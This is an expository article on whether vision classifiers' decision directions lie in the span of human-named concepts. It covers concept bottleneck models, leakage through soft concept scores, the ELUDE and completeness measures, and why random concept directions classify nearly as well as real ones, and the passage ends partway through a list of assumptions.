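# Whether the features vision classifiers use lie in the span of human concepts, and how information leaks through concept scores

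## What does it mean for a classifier's features to lie in the span of human concepts?

Concept-based interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms people already have names for. For image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "zebra" or "black-billed cuckoo", those terms include "striped" and "yellow belly". The networks compute with long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe a network's internal state as a point in one vector space and human thinking as taking place in another, whose axes are an unknown set of concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second. They did not expect this function to be perfect or to cover every human concept.

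When that function is linear, the question becomes fairly exact. A classifier reaches its answer by measuring its internal vector along certain directions, and concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the same space. We can then ask whether the classifier's directions are weighted sums of the concept directions, and what information is lost if they are not.

### The directions that decide a class

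Most vision networks have two parts. A deep stack of layers turns the picture into a feature vector z, a list of d numbers (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common small network). A final linear layer then turns z into one score per class. In the notation of *VisionLogic* (2025), a method for explaining frozen classifiers, the score of class k, its logit, is

Fₖ = bₖ + wₖ · z

where wₖ is the weight vector of class k, bₖ is a constant, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The class with the highest logit wins. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

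Adding the same amount a to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and the sum of the exponentials grow by the same factor, exp(a), which cancels. Adding any vector v to every class's weight vector therefore doesn't change the classifier's output, since every logit gains the same v · z. This means a single weight vector tells us little on its own. If every class had an equally large "fur" component in its weights, for example, fur would have no influence on the prediction. The relative probability of classes j and k depends only on (wⱼ − wₖ) · z, plus a constant.

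The task subspace is the set of all weighted sums of these differences. With C classes it has at most C − 1 dimensions, because every difference wⱼ − wₖ equals (wⱼ − w₁) − (wₖ − w₁), so the C − 1 differences from class 1 give all the others. The task subspace of a classifier that separates benign from malignant skin lesions has one dimension, while that of a classifier for 200 bird species may have 199. If z moves at right angles to the task subspace, no class probability changes.

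### Finding a direction for a concept

Kim and colleagues gave the standard method for finding a concept's direction. They collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart. The concept direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing toward the striped side. For some of their concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The method always returns a vector, even for a set of pictures with nothing in common, so they typically repeat the training 500 times with new random pictures and drop any concept whose effect on the class is not consistent across runs.

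CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can supply concept directions without example pictures. Its image encoder and text encoder place pictures and captions in one shared vector space, so when the feature vectors come from the image encoder, the text encoder's output for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept direction. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the usual practice of scaling each text vector to length one and stacking the vectors into a "concept bank". The words can come from an expert or a database. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked them up in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts that links "cat" to "whiskers" and "sharp claws". They also warned that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign dermatologists look for in melanoma.

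The span of the concept directions c₁, …, cₘ is the set of all vectors a₁c₁ + … + aₘcₘ, where the weights a₁, …, aₘ can be any numbers. The classifier's features lie in this span, in the strict sense, if every difference wⱼ − wₖ is in it.

Part of the answer follows from counting dimensions. A set of m directions spans at most m dimensions. CUB, the bird dataset that most of this research uses, has 200 species and, in its usual form, 112 attributes. If the species' weight vectors are in general position, the attributes cannot span the 199-dimensional task subspace. On the other hand, any d independent directions span the entire d-dimensional feature space, and hence every possible task subspace, regardless of what the directions are called.

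*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) considers a variant of this question in which weights must be zero or more. It compares human-labelled directions with those found by an unsupervised method. Under this restriction, a set of directions generates a cone rather than a span. Two perpendicular axes span a whole plane, but their cone covers only a quarter of it. The restriction makes sense in that paper because each weight represents how strongly a concept is present, which cannot be less than zero. But a classifier can also use negative weights, since "striped" may count against "horse", so the span is the right comparison for classification.

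### Two directions for one concept

The recipe above involves a choice between two kinds of direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction along which a network writes a concept into its vectors from the direction that best reads it back out. In the simplest version of their model, a vector is x = αs + βd, where s is the writing direction, α measures how strongly the concept is present, and βd is everything else, which they call the distractor. Recovering α requires a reading direction w that is perpendicular to d and satisfies w · s = 1.

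Suppose x = αs + βd, where s = (1, 0) is the concept direction and d = (1, 1) is the distractor direction. Then w = (1, −1) recovers α, since w · x = α for any β. But w points 45 degrees away from s. The two directions are the same only when the distractor is perpendicular to the concept.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how far this matters in real vision networks. They added artificial concepts to the training pictures, such as a timestamp printed on one per cent of the melanoma images in a skin dataset, so that they could find the true writing direction by comparing each picture with and without the concept. They then estimated that direction both with a linear classifier, as Kim and colleagues do, and by subtracting the average vector of the pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. The difference of averages was closer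 to the true direction across all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, and on three datasets. The linear classifier was better at separating the pictures, which is what it is trained to do.

Reading directions are the natural choice for defining the concept span here, because a linear layer computes dot products with its input. From now on, "concept direction" means a reading direction. This choice can affect whether a class direction lies in the span. In the small example, s and w span different lines, and a class direction could lie on one but not the other.

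### Projection, and what it leaves behind

Splitting the feature vector z into two parts shows what a classifier loses when it may use only the concepts. The first part, Pz, is the orthogonal projection of z onto the concept span, which is the point in the span nearest to z. The second part, z − Pz, is perpendicular to every concept direction cᵢ, so the concept score cᵢ · z always equals cᵢ · Pz. Someone who knows only the concept scores therefore cannot recover z − Pz.

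A three-dimensional example shows how projecting features onto the concept span can change a classifier's answer. The classifier chooses between classes A and B with no constant terms, and its class difference vector is (1, 1, 1), so it answers A if the three features sum to a positive number and B otherwise. The two concepts are the first two axes. An image with feature vector z = (0.4, 0.3, −1.0) scores 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the classifier answers B. Projecting z onto the concept span gives (0.4, 0.3, 0), which scores 0.7, so the answer becomes A. The projection leaves both concept values unchanged and removes only the third feature, which neither concept describes and which had made the original answer B.

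This test is harsh because it keeps the old weights. If the third feature is always −2.5 times the first in the pictures the classifier is used on, as it is for this z, then a newly trained classifier can do without the third feature. It gives the first concept the weight −1.5 and the second the weight 1, and gets −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, the original score. So a task subspace can lie partly outside the concept span without any loss of accuracy, if the missing part can be predicted from the rest. But the first concept, which counted in favour of A in the original classifier, counts against A in the new one, because its weight now also accounts for the unnamed third feature.

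How a vector splits into a part inside the concept span and a remainder depends on the projection used. A projection is a linear map P that changes nothing when applied a second time (P² = P), and many projections onto the same span discard different things. Suppose the concept span is the horizontal axis of a plane and z = (2, 1). The orthogonal projection maps z to (2, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 1). An oblique projection along the diagonal maps z to (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 1) gives z a total score of 3 in both cases, but the concept part contributes 2 under the orthogonal projection and 1 under the oblique one.

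Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways of estimating a concept subspace. Their models handled text and speech, so the numbers may not carry over to vision, but the geometry does. An ordinary linear classifier and LEACE, a concept-erasure method that uses an oblique projection, both found subspaces from which a person's gender or profession could be read about as well as from the full vectors. Removing the LEACE subspace made the concept nearly unreadable in what remained, but much of it was still readable after removing the linear classifier's subspace, because the network had stored the information more than once. Any statement about how much of a classifier the named concepts "account for" therefore depends on the estimator and the projection used.

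### Classifiers that may use only concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the restriction into the classifier itself. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea and gave it this name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One function, g, maps the picture to k concept scores. A second function, f, often called the label predictor, computes the final answer from those scores alone. In their medical study, the concepts were ten features that radiologists grade on a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. In their bird study, the concepts were the 112 CUB attributes. Converting an existing network only requires resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept label, the value an annotator gave for that concept.

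They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the same true labels, separately. The parts meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's predictions, mistakes included.
- Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's outputs, so that f can adapt to the errors g tends to make.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error. With λ near zero this is an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer. With a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

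The form of the scores matters as much as the training. A hard score is 0 or 1, while a soft score is continuous, either a probability or the raw logit used to compute it. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, independent training gave the label predictor f only zeros and ones, while sequential and joint training gave it logits. If two birds have "yellow belly" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, both round to "present", but a label predictor that receives the soft scores can treat the birds differently.

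A CBM, unlike an ordinary network, lets users intervene by replacing a predicted concept score with the true value and seeing how this affects the answer. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues substituted the true value directly. On the birds, the concept scores were logits, so they could not use a true value of 1 directly and instead set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also changed related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and left out body parts that the photograph did not show. These interventions act on the model and don't provide evidence about cause and effect in knees or birds.

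Intervening on a model by replacing its concept scores with the true concept labels only helps if the scores and labels mean the same thing. When Koh and colleagues did this to a joint x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, its predictions got slightly worse. The label predictor evidently relied on information in the scores other than the concepts.

All this needs concept labels for the training pictures, which few datasets have. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoids this problem. They freeze a trained network and find a direction for each concept, using either CLIP or 50 pairs of example pictures, which can come from a different dataset. They then compute a picture's score along each direction and train a new label predictor on the scores. The predictor is linear, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that a person can read the rest. A user can also edit the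 weights. For example, if every training picture of a table had a dog in it, the user can set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. This edit applies to all future pictures, whereas an intervention corrects only one.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) writes the concept layer as W_c z and the label predictor as a second matrix W_F plus a constant. Together, the two matrices form a single linear map, W_F W_c, whose rows are weighted sums of concept directions. A linear post-hoc CBM is thus an ordinary linear classifier whose weight vectors must lie in the concept span. Because only differences between classes matter, a post-hoc CBM can reproduce the original classifier exactly if and only if the classifier's task subspace lies in that span. Turning the concept scores into probabilities makes the classifier nonlinear but gives it no access to the part of the features outside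 that span. The comparison is less clean for the end-to-end models of Koh and colleagues, because training reshapes the features along with the concept scores and leaves no fixed task subspace to compare with.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their concept scores as a projection onto the concept subspace, but each score is a separate dot product, cᵢ · z divided by the squared length of cᵢ. These scores are the coordinates of the orthogonal projection only when the concept directions are perpendicular to each other. Kim and colleagues had already noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, give directions far from perpendicular. If c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and z = (1, 0), the scores are 1 and 0.8, even though z consists only of c₁. The 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the second concept is largely present. A linear label predictor can undo the overlap, so no information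 is lost.

When the concepts do not suffice, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid. They fix the concept-based predictor, then train a second linear predictor on the whole feature vector and add the two outputs. This residual channel entirely removes the restriction to the span of the concepts, since a linear predictor on the feature vector can use any direction in feature space. The benchmark for the hybrid is therefore the linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the feature vectors with no bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had considered a similar bypass and noted that it prevents clean intervention on a concept, because the bypass may be using that concept too.

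### Two readings of the question

"Do the classifier's features lie in the span of human concepts?" can mean two things.

In the geometric reading, a classifier's features lie in the span of human concepts if the task subspace lies inside the concept span. Once the directions are chosen, we can check this with linear algebra.

On the semantic reading, the question is whether someone who knew only which concepts were present in a picture could name its class as reliably as the classifier does from its features. Suppose an annotator who never makes a mistake marks each concept as present or absent, and someone else sees only this list. If two species have the same list, that person can't tell them apart. The answer depends on the concepts and the labels, not on the network's vectors. It can also depend on how people made the labels. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird annotations by majority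 vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. With labels like these, the list identifies the species as long as no two species share one, which is partly a result of the vote and partly of how the birds differ.

A yes to the geometric question does not imply a yes to the semantic one, as the three-dimensional example shows. The class difference (1, 1, 1) is not in the span of the example's two concepts. We can add a third direction, (1, −1, 1), and call it "loud music", a concept Srivastava and colleagues found in the list an earlier method had generated for describing images. The class difference is then twice the second concept plus the third, so the geometric answer becomes yes. For the picture from before, that gives 2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.9) = −0.3, which is exactly the original score. But we learn nothing about the picture from the label "loud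 music", which could have been any other. Srivastava and colleagues prove more generally that directions drawn at random do just as well once there are d of them.

Even when a concept's name fits the images, its score can carry information that the name does not. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept layer faithful if its scores are as close as possible, on average, to the true concept labels for the task's images. This rules out names that don't fit, such as "loud music". But even the best possible soft score is a probability, so two birds that are both labeled "yellow belly" may get 0.95 and 0.65 because one species tends to be paler. A label predictor can use that difference to tell the species apart. Information in a concept score that the concept label does not contain is called leakage, and it can let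 a model classify well from its concept scores when the labels alone would not be enough.

A set of concepts can also describe the classes well without spanning the features a classifier uses. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths or coffee shops, and shuffled the pairing for the test pictures. The standard network's errors rose sharply because it had learned to rely on the background, although the bird attributes described the species as well as before. Such a classifier uses directions for forests and coffee shops, and there is no reason to expect a list of beak and belly attributes to span them.

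## How much of a trained classifier do human-labelled attributes explain?

Several research groups have tried to split an ordinary trained classifier into a part that named attributes explain and a remainder. Most chose scene classifiers, which sort photographs into places such as "living room" or "crosswalk", because annotators have already marked the objects in large collections of scene photographs.

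### Splitting a class's weights

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split the weight vector of each class into named vectors and a leftover:

wₖ = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Here each qᵢ is the direction of one concept, each sᵢ is a weight, and r is the residual. Taking the dot product of both sides with a picture's feature vector z splits the class score into a contribution sᵢ(qᵢ · z) from each concept and a contribution r · z from the residual. These contributions and the constant bₖ add up to exactly the score the network computed.

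The concept directions came from Broden, a dataset in which objects and their parts are labelled pixel by pixel. For each of 660 objects and parts, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect it at a given location in the network's last feature map, and used the classifier's rescaled weights as q. To keep the lists short, they built each sum one concept at a time, adding the concept that shrank the residual most and then refitting the weights. They kept all the weights positive because they thought people find a concept easier to understand than its negation.

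For one picture of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%. Some other concepts contributed smaller amounts, and the residual contributed 40.2%. For a topiary garden, "hedge" was the largest concept at about 21%, and the residual was about 46%. The garden's list also included "tail" and "sheep", which may make sense if the hedges were cut into animal shapes.

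These examples were better than average. For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the mean residual was 65.9%, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that most of the network's behaviour was orthogonal to the 660 concepts. They give no formula for this percentage, so it could be a share of the weight vectors' length or of the class scores.

Some of that residual comes from constraints on the sum rather than from a shortage of human concepts. Because the weights must be positive, any evidence that "bed" gives against "airport" goes into the residual unless another concept happens to capture it. The 660 directions cannot span ResNet-50's 2,048 features, but they would normally span all or nearly all of ResNet-18's 512. For ResNet-18, a fit that could use all of them, with positive or negative weights, would therefore leave almost no residual.

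Splitting each class's weights separately can also mislead, because only the differences between classes affect the prediction. Suppose the concepts are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the weight vectors of classes A and B are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The residual is (0, 0, 3) for both, about 95% of each vector's length. But the difference between the vectors is (1, −1, 0), which lies entirely in the concept span, so the third feature never influences the choice between A and B. If the weight vectors are (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) instead, the residual is only about 32% of each vector's length, but the difference, (0, 0, 2), lies entirely outside the span. A mean residual of 65.9% could therefore overstate or understate how much of the decision the concepts leave unexplained.

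Zhou and colleagues add that the residual might not approach zero even with a very large dictionary, because a network may use visual features that don't match any natural human concept. This claim is more plausible if it is about meaning than if it is about geometry.

### Classifying from concept scores alone

Another way to measure the named part is to let only the concept scores through and see how well the network still classifies. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a completeness score. Let v be the concept scores of a picture, h the part of the network that comes after the feature layer, and g a function that turns concept scores back into features. The completeness of a set of concepts is

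η = ( max over g of Acc[h(g(v))] − a ) / ( Acc[h(z)] − a )

where Acc is the share of pictures classified correctly and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they allow the network's full accuracy.

One of their networks recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 2%. If a version of the network using only a set of concept scores reached 80%, the completeness of that set would be (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) notes that completeness can exceed 1 in practice, because the version using only concept scores is sometimes more accurate than the original.

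The definition allows any mapping g from concept scores back to features, and Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units. This much freedom in choosing g is part of why random directions can also reach full completeness, as the next section explains.

Completeness does not add up concept by concept, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the concepts explain 60% of the model. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs yes when an odd number of its m concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Any m − 1 of the concepts predict the output no better than chance, so their completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

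The score also compares the network's answers with the true classes rather than with the original network's answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of the pictures if they make their mistakes on different ones. A set of concepts can therefore support a classifier as accurate as the original without reproducing its answers. Yeh and colleagues mostly applied the score to concepts discovered by an algorithm rather than labelled by people. They warn that if such a set is nearly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

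### Imitating a network from a list of attributes

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the concept scores with true labels. It imitates the network starting from a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes annotators marked in a picture. Since the list does not come from the network, it cannot carry the extra information that a soft concept score can. This makes ELUDE the most direct of these tests of the semantic question.

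The procedure has two stages:

1. They run the network on annotated pictures and record the class it outputs, right or wrong. They train a linear model to predict that output from the attribute labels, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
2. They freeze this model and add a second linear model, which reads the network's own features but must first squeeze them into r numbers. They train it to make the combined output match the network's.

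If a is the list of attribute labels, the final class scores are

W a + V(U z)

where W holds the attribute weights, U turns the d features into r numbers and V turns those numbers into class scores. The order of training matters. If both models were trained together with no limit on r, the second could simply copy the network's final layer, and the attributes would get no weight at all.

The share of the network "explained" is the share of held-out pictures for which the imitation outputs the same class as the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a linear model trained directly on the features, with the same pictures, as a ceiling. They needed this ceiling because they trained the imitation on different pictures from those the network learned from.

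### Results for scenes

The scene network was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 kinds of place. The attribute labels came from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, of which 11,839 served for training. For the two coarser tasks Ramaswamy and colleagues used the 112 objects and parts that occurred in at least 150 of these pictures. (That the bird dataset also has 112 attributes is a coincidence.)

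When the network only classified scenes as indoor or outdoor, six attributes explained 95.7% of its outputs, against an upper limit of 97.7%. The weights for sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) favoured "outdoor", while those for floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) favoured "indoor".

The attributes explained much less when the network had to choose among 16 groups of scenes, such as "workplace" or "water, ice and snow". The sparse model kept 29 attributes and explained 46.2% of the outputs, against a ceiling of 78.0%. Adding four unnamed dimensions raised the share explained above 70%, and adding eight raised it above 75%.

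The imitation's agreement with the network varied widely between groups. It agreed on 99.0% of the pictures that the network called "home or hotel" and 93.5% of those it called "commercial buildings or towns", but only 14.2% for "workplace" and zero for seven of the 16 groups. We would see roughly this pattern from a model that calls most indoor scenes a home. For indoor sports and leisure, the only attribute with any weight was "sky", which counted against that group, and the absence of sky is little help in recognising a place like a bowling alley.

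A ceiling of 78.0% is low, given that the network's own output comes from a linear layer on the same features. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of explaining a complex classifier, and for comparison they say Zhou and colleagues explained 65.9% of a network. But 65.9% was the unexplained residual, so the explained share was only about a third. Some of the gap between 78.0% and 100% may instead come from how the scenes were grouped. Choosing the group that contains the most likely of 365 scenes is not a linear operation on the features, so a single linear layer cannot always reproduce it.

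For the full 365-way classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same 660 attributes as Zhou and colleagues. On the ADE20K pictures, the network predicted 121 of the scenes more than 25 times each. The imitation that used only attributes never predicted 46 of these, including "arcade" and "berth". Its agreement with the network was above 80% on only eight scenes, including bedroom, kitchen, bathroom, highway and skyscraper. The combined model explained over 65% of the outputs with 32 unnamed dimensions and over 70% with 64. Finer distinctions between scenes therefore needed more unnamed dimensions, even though the list of attributes had grown from 112 to 660.

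### Results for birds

Ramaswamy and colleagues then applied ELUDE to an ordinary ResNet-18 and to the jointly trained CBM of Koh and colleagues (λ = 1), both of which classify the 200 bird species of CUB.

The true attribute labels explained 26.6% of the ordinary ResNet-18's outputs and 29.4% of the CBM's. This gap of 2.8 percentage points is too small to be reliable, because the test set of about 1,159 pictures gives each figure a standard error of about 1.3 points. The models differed more clearly in how many unnamed dimensions they needed before the explained share passed 80%. The CBM needed 8 and the ResNet-18 needed 32. Even this comparison favours the CBM somewhat, because its feature layer has only 112 numbers and the ResNet-18's has 512.

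This CBM's class directions lie in the concept span by construction, yet the attributes' true values reproduced only 29.4% of its predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the ten most important attributes for each species in the imitation and in the CBM itself. On average, the two lists shared two attributes. They suspect the CBM's attribute scores carry additional information about the species, and point out that rounding the scores to 0 or 1 makes the CBM much less accurate.

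### What a low percentage can mean

The bird figures may partly reflect a lack of data. The CBM had been trained on CUB's training pictures, so Ramaswamy and colleagues divided the 5,794 test pictures and fitted their linear imitation of the CBM on 60% of them, about 17 per species. The linear model had to learn up to 22,400 weights (112 for each of 200 species) from these pictures, and it might well have done better with more.

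Noisy labels may also have lowered the explained share. Koh and colleagues used majority-vote labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. With those labels, 17 pictures per species would be plenty, and a linear model could identify most species unless the sparsity penalty prevented it. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe their labels as annotated for each image, which suggests that they used the uncleaned ones. If so, an annotator who overlooked a yellow belly, or could not see it in the photograph, would lower the explained share even if the network used the belly perfectly.

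Some groups were rare in the scene experiments. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that ADE20K has many more pictures of homes and hotels than of some other groups. When a model is trained to minimise total error under a sparsity penalty, using weights to identify a rare group reduces that error only a little. A true positive rate of zero for such a group therefore does not mean that the attributes could not have identified it.

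Ramaswamy and colleagues also had to choose the size of the sparsity penalty. They plotted the explained share against the number of attributes used and picked the point where the curve levelled off. *UFO* (2023), another method for explaining scene networks, lets the user set how understandable and how faithful an explanation should be. The more understandable explanations matched the network less closely, and the selected concepts changed greatly from one setting to another. The 46.2% for scene groups is therefore best read as the share that one short linear formula explained with these labels. A longer or nonlinear formula might explain more, especially where combinations of attributes matter, as in the odd-number example of Yeh and colleagues.

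Presence labels leave out size, position and degree, a more basic problem that even unlimited clean data would not fix. Images of a street and a skyscraper can both be labelled "building" and "sky", even though they differ in how much of the picture the building and the sky each fill.

For example, suppose a classifier uses only the fraction of the picture that is sky, and answers "desert" if it is more than half. Suppose also that this fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that annotators mark "sky" as present whenever it exceeds 0.1. The best imitation based on the label answers "desert" when sky is marked present and "not desert" otherwise. It matches the classifier on the 50% of pictures that are more than half sky and the 10% with no sky label, or 60% in total. But the classifier uses only the sky direction, so its task subspace lies entirely in the concept span.

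ELUDE tests whether attribute values suffice to predict the output, not whether the attribute directions span the task subspace. Low percentages can occur even when the task subspace lies wholly inside the concept span, as the CBM shows. High percentages can also occur when the network uses features outside that span. For example, the indoor/outdoor network might rely on the colour of the light, which has no label here, and six attributes would still predict its answers because daylight and sky usually occur together.

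The second stage may still use the labelled attributes, because it takes in the full feature vector and can pick up "sky" in finer gradations than the label allows. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this with heatmaps of the image regions that drive each output. The regions behind the unnamed part overlapped with the labelled objects by 6.5% on average, compared with 8.8% for the whole network's output. This suggests that the unnamed part relies somewhat more on other things, such as the surroundings of the main objects, but the drop is small enough that it could well be using the same attributes in more detail.

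The unnamed dimensions capture something that the network uses repeatedly. Ramaswamy and colleagues found these dimensions for the 16 scene groups, then reused them to explain 14 separate classifiers, each of which picks the exact scene within one group. The dimensions explained these classifiers better than random projections of the features did, though not as well as dimensions fitted to each classifier. Some of them seem to match recognisable things, such as castle-like buildings, and a later section covers whether they can be named.

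### Newer networks

All these percentages come from convolutional networks that were already old when the experiments were done, and a vision transformer trained on far more data might give quite different percentages. Searches found no replication of ELUDE on newer networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) breaks vision transformers down into about 6,600 features, but those features were learned without human labels by a sparse autoencoder, an algorithm that looks for a large set of rarely active directions, so this result gives little evidence about whether a list of labelled attributes would have been enough.

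*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents the most closely related recent method. A language model writes 25 short visual descriptions of each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat, and CLIP estimates how well each description fits each region of a picture. The method then finds one direction per description so that the directions, weighted by these estimates, add up as closely as possible to the frozen network's features. For a new picture, it keeps the directions but computes new weights. On 500 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, a ResNet-34 gave the same answer from the rebuilt features as from the original ones almost every time.

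This result is hardly comparable with ELUDE's, though it looks much better. Akash and colleagues fit a separate set of directions for each class, on pictures of that class, and the classifier will probably label almost any positive mixture of directions fitted to cats as "cat". Ten descriptions per class did as well as 25, and so did factors with no names. A high weight for "pointy ears" also doesn't guarantee that a new picture shows pointy ears, because the method picks whichever weights best rebuild the picture's features.

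The names did matter in another test, in which Akash and colleagues removed the most important concepts and measured how much the prediction deteriorated. The deletion score was 0.902 with the CLIP estimates and 0.507 without them. An earlier method with unnamed factors scored higher, at 0.939. On skin lesions, the score with named concepts was only 0.418, because the concepts mostly marked the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, while the network apparently relied on the interior.

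They also tried the method on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and report a negative result. The rebuilt features gave the same answer 98% of the time, but removing the named concepts had almost no effect, with a deletion score of 0.02. This is partly because the network computes its answer from a separate summary vector that the removal leaves unchanged. The concepts were also poorly located. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" highlighted the rocks and water around a crocodile.

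## Why do random directions and nonsense words classify nearly as well as real concepts?

Akash and colleagues found that unnamed factors rebuilt a network's features as well as named ones did. Similarly, when researchers replaced the concepts in concept bottleneck models with random directions, random dictionary words or strings of random letters, the models often classified nearly as well as before. Linear algebra explains much of this.

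### Two linear layers make one

In a linear post-hoc CBM, the concept layer W_c and the label predictor W_F combine into a single linear layer. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem and concludes that the concept layer is mathematically redundant and that the model behaves the same whatever the concepts are.

The concept layer is not always redundant, because the combined layer can use only directions in the concept span. It is redundant only when that span contains every direction the classifier needs. With d-dimensional features, any d linearly independent concepts meet this condition.

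In the three-dimensional example, adding a direction called "loud music" to the first two axes was enough to rebuild the class difference (1, 1, 1). Any direction with a non-zero third entry would have done the same, such as (0.2, −0.5, 0.8):

0.75 (1, 0, 0) + 1.625 (0, 1, 0) + 1.25 (0.2, −0.5, 0.8) = (1, 1, 1)

The same thing works in any number of dimensions. If W_c has d linearly independent rows, its pseudoinverse W_c⁺ satisfies W_c⁺W_c z = z, so the concept scores determine the whole feature vector z. A label predictor can recover z and apply any linear classifier to it in a single layer of weights, because both steps are linear.

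Independent directions can still be hard to use in practice if they are nearly parallel. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are independent, but rebuilding (0, 1) from them takes weights of −10 and 10. Many CBMs penalize large weights, which discourages such solutions. A label predictor trained on such concepts may therefore perform worse than is algebraically possible.

A long concept list can easily have as many concepts as the model has features, d. For ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues took a list of 4,751 concepts from an earlier method, and the ResNet-50 they used has 2,048 features.

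### Fewer directions than features

Srivastava and colleagues worked out what random directions can do when there are fewer than d of them. Their theorem concerns a linear function f(z) = w · z + b, such as the logit of one class. The k concept directions have independent entries from a standard normal distribution. For each random set of directions, we choose the weights and the constant that best rebuild f from the concept scores. The squared error, averaged over pictures and over random sets, satisfies

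E(k) ≤ λmax (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d.

Here ‖w‖² is the squared length of w, and λmax is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. The theorem assumes that the features vary at least a little in every direction. For d = 512, the bound is

- 0.75 λmax‖w‖² with 128 directions,
- 0.5 λmax‖w‖² with 256 directions,
- zero with 512 directions.

With several classes, the errors of their logits add up.

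To prove this, let v be the vector in the concept span that replaces w. The constant absorbs any average difference, so the remaining error is the variance of (w − v) · z, which is at most λmax times the squared length of w − v. If v is the orthogonal projection of w, then w − v is the part of w perpendicular to the span. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, a random span is equally likely to point in any direction, so we can instead fix the span as the first k axes and rotate w at random. Each of the d coordinates of w then has an average square of ‖w‖²/d, so the squares of the d − k coordinates outside the span add up to (1 − k/d)‖w‖² on average.

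A classifier can pick the right class even when its logits are inaccurate, as long as that class still has the highest logit. Small random sets can therefore classify well despite losing much of the logit's variance. When the features vary equally in all directions, the bound is exact, and 128 random directions out of 512 lose three quarters of that variance.

Suppose the features of two classes form round clouds in 512 dimensions, with centres ten standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them is five standard deviations from each centre, so errors are extremely rare. Projecting the features onto 64 random directions shrinks the squared distance between the centres to about an eighth, which leaves them about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The projection doesn't change the spread within each cloud along the directions it keeps. A new classifier trained on the projected features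 would therefore still get only about 4% of the pictures wrong.

The same projection causes more errors when classes lie closer together. If their centres start four standard deviations apart, it raises the error rate from about 2% to about 24%. We should therefore expect random directions to distinguish cats from lorries better than they distinguish similar species of bird.

### Features that fill only a few dimensions

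Real features usually vary far more in some directions than in others. Schmalwasser and colleagues take the extreme case, in which the features don't vary at all outside a small subspace, and show that far fewer than d random directions can then reproduce the classifier exactly. They make three assumptions:

- The features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so z = Us, where s is a list of m numbers and the m columns of U are perpendicular and of length one.
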